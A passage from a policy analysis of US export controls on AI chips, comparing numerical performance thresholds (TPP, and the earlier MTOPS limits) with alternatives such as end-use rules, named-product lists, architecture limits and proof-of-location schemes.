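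The reply works if the aim is to stay ahead, but less well if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of reach, because the company with 10,000 chips can now build what once took 100,000. BIS has both aims. A model that helped design weapons of mass destruction would be dangerous even if American models were better. Aarne and Petrie argue that countries with more computing power can use their better models for defense. That may be true for cyberattacks, but relying on it is riskier for biological weapons.

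### The computer limits of the 1990s

A fixed limit also goes out of date, and the United States has been through this before. In the 1990s it controlled exports of computers by their composite theoretical performance, which it counted in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1996 a company could sell a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in countries such as China and Russia without a license. Presidents Clinton and Bush then announced one increase after another:

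| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that NVIDIA's data center chips improved at nearly the same pace, with the 16-bit speed of each year's best chip doubling about every 16 months. If TPP keeps growing at that rate, the 21,000 limit for case-by-case review will fall from 35% of the best chip's TPP to about 7% in three years.

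The objection about clusters also dates back to at least December 2000, when GAO called the computer controls ineffective because they applied to single machines, while buyers could link uncontrolled computers together. GAO also considered MTOPS an outdated measure. In 2002 it criticized the government for raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS without adequately analyzing the national security consequences. This is the best historical evidence for the criticism of numerical limits, because officials kept the number up to date with the market but neglected to ask what the faster computers would let a foreign military do.

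In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance, a formula that left out operations on short numbers. AI chips then came to rely on short numbers, and in 2022 BIS had to count those operations again with a new formula, TPP. Each formula suited the computers officials were worried about when they wrote it.

Ordinary products can also improve until they exceed a limit, as personal computers did in the 1990s. *A Growing Yard*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, points out that performance limits designed for AI chips can also apply to general-purpose processors (CPUs). CPU makers seldom publish the operations-per-second figure that BIS uses, so they may first have to work out how to calculate it. CSET asks BIS for guidance.

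Regular revision is the obvious remedy, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* suggests a standing group of technical advisers to support it. BIS could also tie the limit to a benchmark that changes over time. If the benchmark were the fastest American chip, Chinese buyers would automatically benefit from American progress. Phillips-Robins and Tan would instead use the best chips that China can make in commercial quantities. That would require new estimates of Chinese production, so companies would lose some of the certainty of a fixed number.

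### Why a number still helps

A published numerical threshold lets a company work out whether a chip will need an export license before it spends years designing the chip. When the government instead imposes a license requirement by letter, the company may find out only after it has made the product, as NVIDIA did with the H20 in 2025.

A numerical threshold also leaves less room for favoritism, because chips with the same figures get the same classification whoever makes them. This argument has limits, since BIS wrote the 21,000 threshold to carry out President Trump's decision on the H200, but once BIS had published it, any other company whose chip scored below it could ask for the same treatment.

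Outsiders can also check a chip's figures by testing the chip in a laboratory. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but Ansari notes that regulators there rely on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to verify them. Outsiders can't tell from a finished model how much computing went into training it.

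This matters because computing power affects what AI can do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it the most robust tracker of AI capabilities and compares chips with the nuclear materials and chemical ingredients that governments already control. The comparison holds only partly, because better software can cut the computing power needed for a given AI capability by a factor of ten, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays the same.

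### Questions that go beyond the chip

BIS's newer rules cover much more than chip capability, which suggests that disclosure has not narrowed regulators' attention to it. Of the nine certifications in the January 2026 rule, seven concern something other than the chip's capability, such as supply to US customers, military users or the buyer's physical security. Morrison Foerster explain that under the November rule, the need for a license depends on whom a data center serves as well as how much computing power it provides them.

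The rules treat questions about the chip differently from questions about the buyer. The chip's figures must meet exact limits and be tested in a laboratory, while most of the information about the buyer comes from the buyer. For example, a description of physical security is enough, and no rule sets a minimum standard for it. Whether something can be measured seems to have affected how strictly BIS checks the answer more than whether BIS asks about it.

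BIS's explanation of the November rule also lends the critics some support. In its announcement, BIS presented the rule mainly as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions, which is a reasonable aim but takes the older limits as given. A rule designed around what Chinese companies could do with rented chips might not have used the 3A090 thresholds to decide which chips it covered.

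### What the alternatives would ask exporters to disclose

Moving away from capability limits wouldn't free exporters from disclosure. It would mostly change what they have to reveal.

| Approach | What the exporter would disclose | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limits | Performance figures for each model | Chipmakers can design to the limit |
| End-use rules | Customers, their owners and their work, with updates after the sale | Most of the facts belong to other companies |
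| Named-product lists | Model numbers and any changes to listed models | A new product isn't on the list |
| Official discretion | Whatever officials ask about the sale | Companies can't predict the answer |
| Limits on architecture | The chip's internal design | Trade secrets, and AI models that change |
| Proof of location | Regular evidence that the chips haven't moved | Location doesn't reveal use |

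End-use rules come closest to what the critics want, but they are also the most intrusive, because an exporter would have to collect its customers' business secrets for years. Even full access might not show whether a use is malicious. Aarne and Petrie point out that malicious purpose isn't a property of a computation. A chip does the same arithmetic whether a model is looking for flaws in a computer system on behalf of its owner or an attacker.

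A rule that lists products by name needs the least technical disclosure. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a government letter that restricted AI models by name, requiring a license before Anthropic could transfer its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. Officials can write such a letter quickly and don't have to define a dangerous model, but a competitor's equally capable model isn't covered until officials name it too. For chips, officials would also have to decide whether a renamed or slightly altered version is still the listed product, and would probably ask for its performance figures to find out.

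Ning and Wentzlaff favor limits on architecture, which would let BIS predict more accurately how a chip will run today's models. But companies would have to declare details such as the size of the chip's caches and matrix units. They publish some of these but would want to keep others confidential, especially before launch. A small company might also need outside engineers to tell it whether its design was legal.

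rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes letting companies sell more chips abroad if they can prove where the chips are. It cites a BIS program, part of the rescinded AI Diffusion Rule, that would have required approved data centers to show that their chips hadn't left the country.

These approaches can also be combined. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have officials consider a chip's specifications, the buyer, the intended use and the number of chips in the same license decision. BIS already does much of this for the H200. The exporter therefore has to disclose information about nearly all of these factors, which is why selling an H200 to China takes much more paperwork than selling a gaming card.

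Gupta and colleagues suggest that the government, rather than exporters, do the measuring. It would first identify uses of AI that threaten public safety and write benchmark tests for them. It would then train models on restricted hardware, test them, and compare their scores with what Chinese companies can do. Exporters would have little new to disclose. These tests would reflect what the chips enable much better than TPP does. But a chipmaker can't run a weapons benchmark on a processor it hasn't built yet, so BIS would still have to turn the results into a figure that engineers can calculate.
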